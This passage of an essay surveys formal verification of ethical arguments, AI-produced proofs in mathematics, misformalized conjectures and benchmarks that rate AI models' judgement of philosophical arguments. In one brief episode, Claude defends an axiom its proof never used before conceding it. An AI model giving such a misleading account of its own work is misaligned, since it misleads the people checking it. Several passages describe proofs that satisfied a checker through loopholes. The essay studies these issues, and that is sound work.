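This shows that the repaired argument is valid, which we don't know about most arguments in ethics. But people who reject Gewirth's conclusion usually reject the step from needing freedom to having a right to it, and Isabelle can't show that we should accept that step.

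Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law is a harder case. It tells us to act only on maxims that we could will everyone to follow, where a maxim is a plan of the form "I will do X to achieve Y". In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) adopts one popular reading, on which a maxim is permissible if and only if X would still be an effective way to achieve Y in a world where everyone who wanted Y did X. This is the only moral premise. The other premises are rules about rational agents, such as that they don't will a thing and its opposite, and facts about the world.

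Olson derives from these that Karli must not borrow travel money on a false promise to repay it, murder a rival for a job, or refuse to ever help anyone. In the promise case, everyone in the imagined world who needs travel money lies to get it, so nobody believes such promises and Karli's lie gets her nothing. She would therefore will both that her lie works and that it doesn't.

These proofs are on paper, though Olson notes that an earlier formalization by Singh was tested in Isabelle in 2022. It is impressive that such a thin moral premise leads to three sensible verdicts, but the verdicts also depend heavily on the factual premises. One of these is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever breaks one, which is plainly untrue. Olson acknowledges that promising survives the occasional lie, and that the logic would need a way to express "most" and "few" to allow for this.

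The premise also seems to rule out harmless plans. Suppose Karli gets up at dawn to have a beach to herself. If everyone who wanted an empty beach did the same, the beach wouldn't be empty, so her plan fails the test in the same way as the murder. Philosophers have long raised cases like this against Kant's formula, and these cases would be good tests for any formal version.

Olson's main worry is how to describe the maxim. If we describe the murder as "destroying a collection of cells", which is true but leaves out what matters, it may count as permissible. Olson cites philosophers who think choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement. If so, the logic reduces the judgement people must supply but doesn't eliminate it.

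In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) suggest that developers should build ranked moral properties into an AI system's training from the beginning. They wrote a short program to show how the ranking would work. Protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respect for autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. Non-discrimination is a strict rule that overrides all of these. To compare two actions, the program finds the highest priority at which they differ and chooses the action with fewer violations there.

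In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, while a false answer violates only truthfulness, so the program selects the lie. Nobody had to write a rule that lying is allowed when it saves a life. If two actions have the same violations, the program reports that it can't choose between them.

It's good that the program reports ties, since a hidden tie-breaker would look like a moral judgement. But the ties aren't always hard cases. The program only records whether an action endangers human life, so endangering one person would tie with endangering a thousand if the actions were otherwise alike. Somebody would have to notice this and add a property for the number of people at risk.

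Drechsler and Plump write that formal properties can't determine which ethics a society ought to choose, or make up for a wrong model of the world. Someone also has to tell the program whether an action is manipulative, and the six cases about Irving and Tonya showed that deciding this can be most of the problem.

### Gödel's proof of God's existence

A good test of these methods comes from outside ethics. In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote an argument, about a page long, that God exists. It starts from axioms about "positive" properties, so it was already nearly precise. Philosophers had debated it for decades when Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo reported in 2016 that an automated prover had found Gödel's original axioms inconsistent.

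Gödel made a small mistake when he defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily brings all the thing's other properties with it. He left out the requirement that the thing has the essence. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself, so it is trivially true that anything that had it would have every other property too. This property is therefore an essence of everything under Gödel's definition. He also defined a thing as existing necessarily only if something must always have each of its essences. Since nothing can have this one, nothing can exist necessarily. This contradicts his axioms, which imply that something could.

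Restoring the missing requirement removes the contradiction. The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument includes the requirement, as did one of Gödel's own earlier drafts. This is encouraging for ethics, because a prover found a flaw in a famous argument and the flaw was easy to fix once people understood it.

Isabelle's logic has no built-in notion of possibility, so researchers translate "possibly" and "necessarily" into statements about possible worlds. The translation can express things that the language of the argument can't, such as "being at world w". If a prover uses a term like this, its proof is correct for the translation but may not establish anything about the argument. *Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller, 2026) describes a program that searches finished proofs for such terms.

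He ran it on 427 results from an earlier study he wrote with Scott. The proofs of 313 passed. The proofs of the other 114 contained unnecessary terms that a prover had added, but he confirmed that each of these results has another proof that passes. The earlier results therefore held, though nobody could be sure of that before the check.

That study also left three open questions, mainly about whether parts of the argument still work under weaker assumptions about necessity. In July 2026 Benzmüller suggested in a talk that current AI systems might help settle them. Proofs for the main questions followed within a day, but he didn't circulate them because they seemed to rely on names for worlds.

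Benzmüller then found proofs without such names, but they used a loophole. Under one axiom, combining any number of positive properties gives a positive property, and "any number" includes zero. He thought this settled the questions "too cheaply to convince", so he changed the axiom to require at least two different properties. He then settled all three questions again, although one version of the argument also needed a change to a definition. Both Isabelle and Lean accept the results.

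This is close to the result the proposal is meant to produce. People had written down exact questions, and answers came quickly once someone tried them with AI help. But if the only test had been whether Isabelle accepted a proof, both the first and second answers would have passed. A precise statement should therefore specify which terms a proof may use and rule out empty cases. Whoever writes it won't think of every loophole, so an expert will probably still need to check the answer.

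### Asking Claude for new theorems

In three sessions in 2026, the writer Michael Dickens asked Anthropic's model Claude to come up with a new impossibility proof in moral philosophy. He gave it different guidance each time.

In the first proof, Claude argued that we can't escape Arrhenius's theorem about populations by being uncertain which moral theory is right. Dickens found this somewhat interesting but obvious. The second proof concerned people who want both to maximise welfare and to reduce the most serious individual complaints. Claude concluded that their preferences must either be intransitive or reduce to a single scale. Dickens noticed that this followed from the definition of reducing complaints alone, so the part about welfare was irrelevant. In the third, Claude listed five reasonable conditions on how a well-behaved AI agent should act and proved that no agent can meet them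 all. This was a trivial special case of Sen's theorem, which Tang and Lin's program had handled in 2009.

Dickens only gave the proofs a quick check for errors. He did credit Claude with pointing out the weaknesses of the second and third without being asked.

A commenter was harsher. Arrhenius's theorem applies to any complete and transitive ranking of populations, so it obviously still applies if the ranking comes from weighing several theories. Claude had also added an axiom that its proof never used. Claude nearly admitted this, then defended the axiom, and finally conceded that the result holds without it. Another axiom covered populations that differ by "at most some fixed bounded amount", but any two populations differ by some bounded amount, so it wasn't clear what the axiom excluded. The commenter had found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, including at following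 arguments and finding counterexamples.

This was a small test of one model at one time, and the commenter suspected that Claude hadn't been using its extended reasoning mode. Models improve quickly, so the result may already be out of date. The test also differed from the proposal, in which people would find the conditions worth testing. Dickens told Claude what kind of theorem he wanted but didn't give it a question, so Claude had to find those conditions itself. He thinks this is the hard part, since the mathematics in most such proofs is easy.

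If Dickens is right, the trial gives people a reason to write the questions themselves. The commenter's experience is more discouraging, because a model that can't follow an argument in formal philosophy won't do well even with a good question. It would be much better evidence if a model settled an open question about populations, voting or fair shares that people had stated beforehand. Benzmüller's case comes close, but it concerns the existence of God, and an expert had to reject the first two answers.

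### Libraries for economics and voting

AI has been more useful for turning existing research into machine-checked proofs. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library that language models wrote for research where economics and computer science overlap, including work on voting and fair division. By July 2026 it contained complete formal versions of 20 papers and partial versions of 4 more, in almost a million lines of code. Formalizing one paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. Garg hopes that AI systems will eventually use the library to prove new theorems.

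Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to read most of those lines. People still have to check that each formal statement matches the one in the paper, and Garg reports that this is where errors are most common. The library therefore collects each paper's definitions and theorems in one short file for people to read, and a language model also compares them with the original.

People can also make mistakes when translating a formal result back into English. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, study when we can describe someone's preferences by giving each part of an outcome a score and adding up the scores. This matters to anyone who wants to treat overall value as a sum. They report a machine-checked proof that one condition, called double cancellation, doesn't follow from several others, so theorists have to assume it. Their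 evidence is an example that meets the other conditions but, they write, fails this one.

However, the example is itself a ranking by sums, and every ranking by sums meets double cancellation in its usual form. Suppose outcomes have two parts, with scores f and g. The condition is that if (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) is at least as good as (c, x). With sums, the two assumptions are

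f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x) and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y).

If we add the inequalities and cancel f(b) and g(y), we get the conclusion, f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x). So the theorem that Lean accepted is probably narrower than the sentence most readers will remember, and the proof can be correct even if that sentence is wrong. The theorem's formal name refers to a dense grid of values used in constructing the scores, and the example may well lack such a grid.

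One way to reduce this risk is to have experts write the statements and leave only the proofs to AI. Garg describes a separate library, also called EconCSLib, that Bei and colleagues are developing this way. People who know both Lean and the subject write the main definitions by hand, and a language model helps with the proofs. This is slower, but it lets researchers state open problems exactly, in terms that other people have already checked.

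## What exact problem statements have done for AI in mathematics

Mathematicians have already tried leaving proofs to AI on a large scale. They have thousands of exactly stated open problems, some written more than a century before any AI existed to work on them. Mathematics therefore provides the best available evidence of what the proposal could achieve, though it is also the subject that suits the proposal best.

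### Statements that came before their proofs

In May 2025, Google DeepMind released Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mathematical statements written in Lean, which it still maintains. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the collection contains 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are solved problems, most of which still lack a formal proof. The other 2,994 are supporting facts, mainly tests of definitions. Nearly half of the collection comes from problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular.

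Each entry has an English version, a Lean version and a gap for the proof. Anyone who fills the gap with a proof that Lean accepts has answered the formal question. Some questions also ask for an answer, such as the smallest number with some property, which goes in a second gap. Lean can't check whether that answer is informative, so a person has to reject correct but uninformative answers like "the smallest number with that property". A question that asks for the fairest rule would have the same problem, because "whichever rule is fairest" would be a correct answer.

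Existing statements have made it easier to confirm major results. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It implies that if such a map changes volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, it never sends two different points to the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. A formal proof then confirmed it against the statement already in the repository. Nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit the counterexample, which is the reason for fixing verification criteria in advance. Liu adds in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

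The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, are a more awkward case. A prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. The Lean version of the proof used the repository's statement with only technical changes.

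But most people who mention the problem mean a fluid with no outside force. The official wording from 2000 lists four alternatives. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes the two that OpenAI proved, both of which allow a force. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. Its proof satisfied the official wording but didn't answer the question most people cared about. The exact wording still helped, because everyone could see which part remained unsolved. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of breakdown without a force on 20 November.

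On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced in work with Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine much about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code with a short explanatory note. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

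The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists the four checks involved, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published before the announcement. People have to confirm that the Lean version of the hypothesis means the same as the ordinary one, that the code compiles, that it ends in a proof of that version, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. Software does most of the checking for the last three. The first needs a mathematician, but the statement is only a few lines long.

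### What people learn from a proof they can't read

The checks show that the Riemann hypothesis is true but don't explain why. This may be a common problem with AI proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measures how much formal proofs are shortened by proving a repeated step once and reusing it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73 percent of the possible reduction in length, while the AI-written proofs achieve 31 percent. The gap is smaller, 86 percent against 55 percent, for proofs that don't call automated tools.

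If a proof in ethics is valid, any mistake must be in the premises, which are in the theorem's statement. People who dislike a moral conclusion want to know where the argument went wrong, so an unreadable proof would seem even less satisfying than in mathematics, but they can look for the mistake without reading the proof. Arrhenius's theorem about populations would be nearly as useful if its proof were a million lines long, because a reader who wants to avoid its conclusion only has to choose which of its conditions or assumptions to reject.

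A readable explanation can also differ from the proof that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean accepted the theorem although the original argument was wrong.

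They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on fluids, including a lemma whose Lean version is weaker than the written one. They accept that the main theorem is correct but warn that Lean's check doesn't cover the written argument. This matters for ethics because most readers would read an AI's essay about a moral theorem and ignore the code.

### Success rates when people count the failures

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, surveyed 32,944 mathematics papers from March to August 2026. Among the papers that disclosed a substantial contribution from AI, they found 717 entries for named open problems, 71 percent of which the papers' authors described as fully resolved. That figure is not a success rate, because people rarely write papers about failed attempts. So far, AI has mostly answered questions that people had already asked. In the survey, 1,225 papers used AI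 to construct proofs and only 146 used it to formulate problems.

Two studies fixed the list of problems beforehand. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., May 2026) reports running an agent called AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 open Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5 percent, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, solved the same nine Erdős statements but cost more on the hardest ones. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from a check the system can run by itself.

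Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine results belong to seven problems, only four of which the agent unambiguously resolved. For the other three, it had settled some parts, a variant, or certain readings of an unclear word.

Adamczewski and Bloom therefore built a harder test. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website for Erdős problems, chose the most interesting and difficult ones still open in August 2026. The test contains 68 formal conjectures from 65 problems. Each AI got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. In the September 2026 results, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3 percent, and the four other models resolved none. These results predate the November proofs, so the best score may be higher now.

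Extra attempts with bigger budgets raised GPT-6 Astra's total to five, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000. One of the five was a question Erdős had worked on since 1931. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different groups have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but the model proved that there is no such fraction.

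The low scores are compatible with the famous proofs. The benchmark allows no human help, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months. It also gives no credit for partial progress, even for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one. Someone who posts an exact question about ethics should probably expect most cheap attempts to fail, but others can try again when they have a better system or more money.

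It is less clear that the questions have to be in Lean. In the second round of the First Proof project, mathematicians gave four AI systems ten unpublished problems in ordinary mathematical English. Seven of the problems received at least one passing solution. However, a pool of thirty experts had to review 39 submissions, and each new system would need another review. Exact ordinary language may be enough for an AI to find an answer, but formal language makes the answer easy to check.

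### How exact statements go wrong

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Solvers to Research* that a formal translation can have a valid proof and still change the meaning of the original. Contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 such misformalizations, which *Formal Conjectures* sorts into three levels. At the translation level, the source was clear but the person writing the Lean version made a mistake. At the underspecified level, the source left something unsaid, and at the source level, the source itself was wrong.

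| Level | Type of error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntax, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 | 3% |
| Translation | A Lean term that works differently from what the writer assumed | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | Misrepresentation, such as a missing condition | 140 | 48% |
| Underspecified | A convention that the source takes for granted | 23 | 8% |
| Source | A mistake that crept in as people repeated the problem | 15 | 5% |
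| Source | A mathematical mistake in the original | 1 | 0.3% |

About 87 percent of the errors were therefore in translation. In one, a contributor defined a class of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. But in Lean every polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those beyond its highest power are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so Lean would have accepted any claim about all such polynomials.

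These figures cover only errors that someone noticed. Mistakes in the source are harder to spot for a Lean expert who doesn't know the subject, so their true share may be larger.

The one mathematical mistake was in Erdős problem 728. Roughly, it asks whether a!b! can divide n!(a + b − n)! when a and b are each at least a small fixed fraction of n and a + b exceeds n by more than a certain multiple of log n. (Here n! means 1 × 2 × … × n.) The published wording set no upper limit on a + b, which makes the problem trivial. If we let a equal n and make b as large as we like, both expressions equal n!b!, so one divides the other.

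With an upper limit, the problem is nontrivial. In January 2026 it became the first Erdős problem recognised as solved by an AI on its own, with no earlier solution in the literature. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Harmonic's Aristotle system produced the Lean proof after OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro suggested that the problem could be solved.

In problem 978, the attempt to formalize the question exposed conditions that the original had left out. It asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are "(k − 2)-power-free". For degree 5, this means that no prime's cube divides f(n). But consider

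f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 8, so f(n) is too. Since 8 is the cube of 2, f(n) is never cube-free and the answer is trivially no. After several attempts to formalize the problem, conditions were added to its wording to rule out cases like this. The degree must be more than 3 and not a power of two, and no prime's (k − 2)th power may divide every value of f.

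Problem 741 was unclear for a different reason. Part of it depends on "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. For the even numbers, this share approaches one half as we count higher. But for numbers with an odd number of digits, it never settles. It is about 91 percent if we stop at 999, 9 percent at 9,999 and 91 percent at 99,999. Mathematicians can require that the share settles on one value (exact density), or they can use the highest or lowest level that it keeps returning to (upper and lower density).

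AlphaProof Nexus disproved the conjecture for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open. If someone had asked only whether Erdős was right, the answer would have depended on how the person writing the Lean version interpreted "density".

### How the repository repairs its statements

The repository's maintainers assume that some statements will be wrong and look for mistakes in three ways.

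First, contributors write small tests for any new definition. For example, a test could state that the polynomial x + 1 has only odd coefficients. Anyone who had tried to prove this from the faulty definition would have failed and found the mistake. More than a third of the statements in the collection are tests or other basic facts about definitions, and nearly all of them have proofs. The tests work much like the test cases in a precise statement about ethics.

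Second, AI systems regularly try to prove and disprove the statements. When one succeeds, people inspect the result, since a proof that comes too easily can mean the statement is flawed. *Formal Conjectures* reports that these inspections mostly uncover flawed statements.

Third, people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, and other mathematicians later audit the collection. They also send corrections to the original sources. The repository keeps dated versions that nobody may change, and corrections go into the next version, so people can check which wording an older result was for.

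These checks save the most work when they come before the proofs, because if the main theorem is wrong, everything proved on the way to it is wasted. In *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI agents turns whole research papers into Lean. Before any agent starts on the proofs, a separate reviewer compares each formal theorem with the original, since an agent that judges its own work tends to be overconfident. The reviewer can report a mismatch but can't edit the theorem. An ethics project could copy this by having people who didn't write a statement approve it before any AI works on it.

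Even so, an audit of 100 statements from the repository, half of them solved research problems and half simpler facts, found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, and at most two of them had a trivial shortcut, so a suspiciously easy proof would have exposed at most two of the 14 mistakes. Attempts at disproof might have caught some of the four impossible ones, but people had to find the rest by comparing the statements with their sources.

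### Whether value questions would behave the same way

This loop works only if an easy proof is a sign that the statement misstates the question, and if experts agree on what the question was supposed to mean. Ethics may not meet these conditions.

Easy answers have already exposed flawed problem statements in ethics and related fields. Economists saw this with the ranking that treats all infinite futures but one as tied, and Benzmüller with his proofs that relied on an empty case. AI systems could find many more such loopholes, and people could close them before anyone relies on the statements.

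But an easy proof in ethics may also be a discovery. Once someone pointed out that a could equal n in problem 728, nobody had a reason to defend the literal wording. The argument from mere addition to the Repugnant Conclusion is also short, yet some philosophers accept its conclusion. If the maintainers of an ethics collection repaired every statement that led quickly to an unpopular conclusion, they would be protecting popular opinion from arguments. A safer rule would be to repair a statement only if people on both sides of the dispute agree that the easy answer misses the point.

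The larger difference is probably that mathematicians agree more about what their questions mean. They could correct problem 978 because they knew roughly what Erdős wanted to ask. In ethics, two people can mean different things by "better off" without either having misread a source. The levels of error depend on there being an intended question for the formal version to match. Many value questions have no single intended version, so we should expect far more trouble at the underspecified level than the 8 percent in mathematics.

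Mathematicians don't always agree either. When a problem on Bloom's list could be read as several questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its "spirit", and he calls the selection of problems personal and subjective. A number theorist who dislikes his choices can publish another list. It would be more worrying if one person chose the official meaning of "fair" for a collection that governments and AI companies relied on.

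The best reply is to state every serious reading of a value question separately, as happened with density. Formal Conjectures already encourages contributors to formalize the same claim in several ways. The number of versions grows quickly. A question with five vague words and three readings of each has 3⁵ = 243 versions, far too many for a human philosopher. But at $300 per version, an AI could attempt them all for about $73,000, a third of what the attempts on Bloom's problems cost. If every version it settled had the same answer, people could stop arguing about what those words mean. If the answers changed only with the reading of "better off", people would know that the disagreement over that phrase was the one that mattered.

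This works only for the parts of a question that a proof can settle. Other criteria, such as whether people agree when they apply a definition to new cases, need specially designed tests, and such tests are unreliable even in mathematics. Another benchmark of open problems uses a separate checking program for each problem. In July 2026, its maintainers removed two because the programs might not have recognised correct solutions.

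A further risk is that AI will work on the questions people have written down and neglect the others. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) gave three AI models the histories of nine Lean projects and asked them to take the next step at each point. Between 59 and 92 percent of the definitions that the models modified contained a marked gap, compared with 19 percent for the humans who had worked on the projects. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. If the pattern holds, writing down a value question is a good way to get AI to work on it. But if people can formalize only the questions about dividing goods, AI might do a great deal of work on those and very little on what makes a life go well.

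## Experiments on AI judgement where no proof is available

A proof assistant can't check whether a surgeon who chooses reassuring words manipulates her patient, or whether avoiding envy is worth some waste. For later AI systems to help with questions like these, people need another way to tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers have recently tested several possible methods, mostly by comparing AI models' judgements with people's.

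### Experts who rate arguments

Cooper and colleagues built LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the collection of rated arguments that includes the approval voting example. Each item starts with a position text, which argues for some view. One or more critiques then attack the position. Human experts read each critique and give it seven ratings between 0 and 1:

- centrality: how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false
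- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness: how much of the critique is true
- clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing
- single issue: whether it sticks to one problem
- overall quality

An AI model then rates the same critiques using the same instructions, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'.

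One position text is about the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers think that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from purely factual premises. The text offers a supposed counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, so someone who believes that Bertie has no duty to marry anyone can still accept it. Another critique objects to premise 2. The argument works only if this premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

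Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to bridge the gap, so checking only whether the conclusion is right cannot distinguish them. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9. It identified premise 1 as describing a belief, but still classified the "ought" inside that belief as a moral premise.

The numbers have fairly exact meanings. Suppose a position states that X and Y each have a 50 percent chance of being true, independently of each other, and that either would be enough for Z. Z then has a 75 percent chance. A critique that completely refutes X has a strength of 1. It lowers the chance of Z to 50 percent, which is a third less, so its centrality is one third. Strength times centrality is the share of the position that the critique refutes, in this case a third. Adding a second, mistaken argument would lower the critique's correctness but usually not its strength. A critique that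 only reports that most philosophers disagree gets a strength of 0.

### How far the experts agree

By August 2026, LMCA contained 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the critiques. At least 782 critiques, more than half, have only one rating. A model with a high score is therefore largely predicting what one careful person thinks of an argument. If she consistently underrates some kind of argument, a model that judges it correctly loses points.

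In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested how much this matters. Four to six people separately rated up to 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. The researchers measured disagreement as a weighted average of the gaps on the different criteria, with half the weight on the overall rating. Each person's ratings differed from the group's eventual average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. The ratings from GPT-5, the best model they tested, differed from that average by 0.17.

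The instructions told raters not to change a rating just because others disagreed, but a long discussion can still wear people down. The first ratings are therefore better evidence. They were closer to the average final ratings than GPT-5's were, although that average includes each person's own final ratings. In at least one case, people who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This supports the idea that people can judge arguments more easily than answers.

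Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One concerned the view that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth. On that view only the second is unfree to walk, which seems odd according to the critique. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing each rater found the comparison. Another disagreement concerned a position text proposing that the state make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. Ratings of a critique based on people's right to choose where they live ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters couldn't agree on how far the position had already allowed for that cost.

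Differences in interpretation caused more problems than differences in moral intuition. Raters often disagreed about what a text was trying to prove, or about how much background knowledge to assume. For example, one critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for somebody. Many people find this view attractive at first, but philosophers have published strong objections to it. It is unclear whether the critique should get credit for the view's initial appeal or lose points because of the objections.

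Defining the terms and stating what form an answer should take would prevent many of these misunderstandings, and listing known objections would help with the rest. Exact wording may therefore make a question easier to judge even if no proof can ever settle it.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index, on which random guessing scores 0.

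| Part | What a model does | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates critiques of arguments | 60% | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that should fit together | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers questions about choices that involve predictions or copies of oneself | 20% | About 100 |

The ceiling for LMCA is about 85, not 100, because the experts' own ratings vary. With these weights, the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The best model on 10 August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, give or take 2.1. Top scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, with no sign of slowing, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best score is probably higher now.

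Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall together, so a model that rated every critique exactly 0.2 too high would still score 100. Someone who wants AI to reject every critique below 0.5 would therefore need to check separately that the model's 0.5 means the same as the experts'. This was a serious problem in 2025, when only a few leading models had smaller squared errors than a program that gave every critique the average rating of just over 0.3.

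DTBench separates questions that have correct answers from questions that don't. It covers puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. People disagree about whether you should take both boxes, but there is a correct answer to what a particular theory of choice recommends. According to Epoch AI, the test has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes, which don't count towards the score. Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent of the 407 right, so models have nearly mastered reasoning about these puzzles, but their success doesn't tell us which theory to believe.

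It's also unclear how much training on mathematics helps with less exact questions. In the 2025 experiments, models with a reasoning mode judged critiques about as well with it on as with it off. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this mode mainly on mathematics and computer code, and that the skill doesn't carry over. If so, success with Erdős problems is weak evidence that a model can judge an argument about fairness. Cooper and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, though, and scores have risen a good deal since.

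### What consistency can show

ACCoRD tests whether a model's opinions contradict each other. If a model gives a 60 percent chance that eating meat is wrong, it can't sensibly give a 70 percent chance both that eating meat is wrong and that governments should ban it, because the second claim includes the first. ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 consistency tests written by models, but only the 567 that researchers checked and approved count towards the index.

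Tests like these are attractive because nobody needs to know the right answer. If a model fails, at least one of its answers is wrong, but passing is much weaker evidence that its answers are right. A model that gives the two claims about meat probabilities of 2 and 1 percent passes, and so does one that gives them 98 and 97 percent, but the two models can't both be close to the truth. A model that answers 50 percent to everything also passes, though it would fail a test that asked about three mutually exclusive theories, since they can't each have a 50 percent chance. We couldn't learn which of the first two models to trust from any number of these tests.

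*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that many models fail simple consistency checks, including ones about a claim and its negation, and that larger models are sometimes less consistent than smaller ones. This doesn't mean that larger models reason worse overall, because they may spread probability differently over related claims, which can make them less consistent in one respect and more robust in another.

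A model that contradicts itself on two copies of the same question has made a mistake, but one that changes its answer after hearing a good objection may have done what we want. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), models had to defend their answers to moral dilemmas under questioning. Two other models scored each defence, partly on whether it kept to a stable position. The paper acknowledges that a low stability score can reflect a legitimate change of mind. A precise statement could require a model to answer consistently when it has the same information, and to give a reason whenever it later changes an answer.

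### Definitions that grow longer without getting better

The proposal relies on people using test cases to improve definitions. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had AI models do this by themselves. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple first definitions of 20 concepts, including several that matter in ethics, such as consent, cheating and forgiveness. For each concept, one copy of a model looked for a case that the definition got wrong, another copy repaired the definition, and the two copies repeated the process.

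Some counterexamples were good. The first definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself, and everyone agreed that he is still playing a game. Others were bad. When a definition required neighbours to live close to each other, a model objected that a rural family's nearest neighbours may live two miles away. Human raters answered that two miles can be close in the countryside.

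In the longest experiment, three models took turns at random for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus 4.5's ratings of their accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then stayed flat. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 percent to 9 percent, so most of the later repairs fixed problems that didn't exist. The models had instructions not to simply list exceptions, but the definitions turned into lists. Showing a model all the previous rounds didn't help.

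These results suggest that AI systems need a word limit, like the one in the manipulation example, even more than people do. They also suggest that the limit should be part of the criterion, since instructing the systems to follow it may not be enough.

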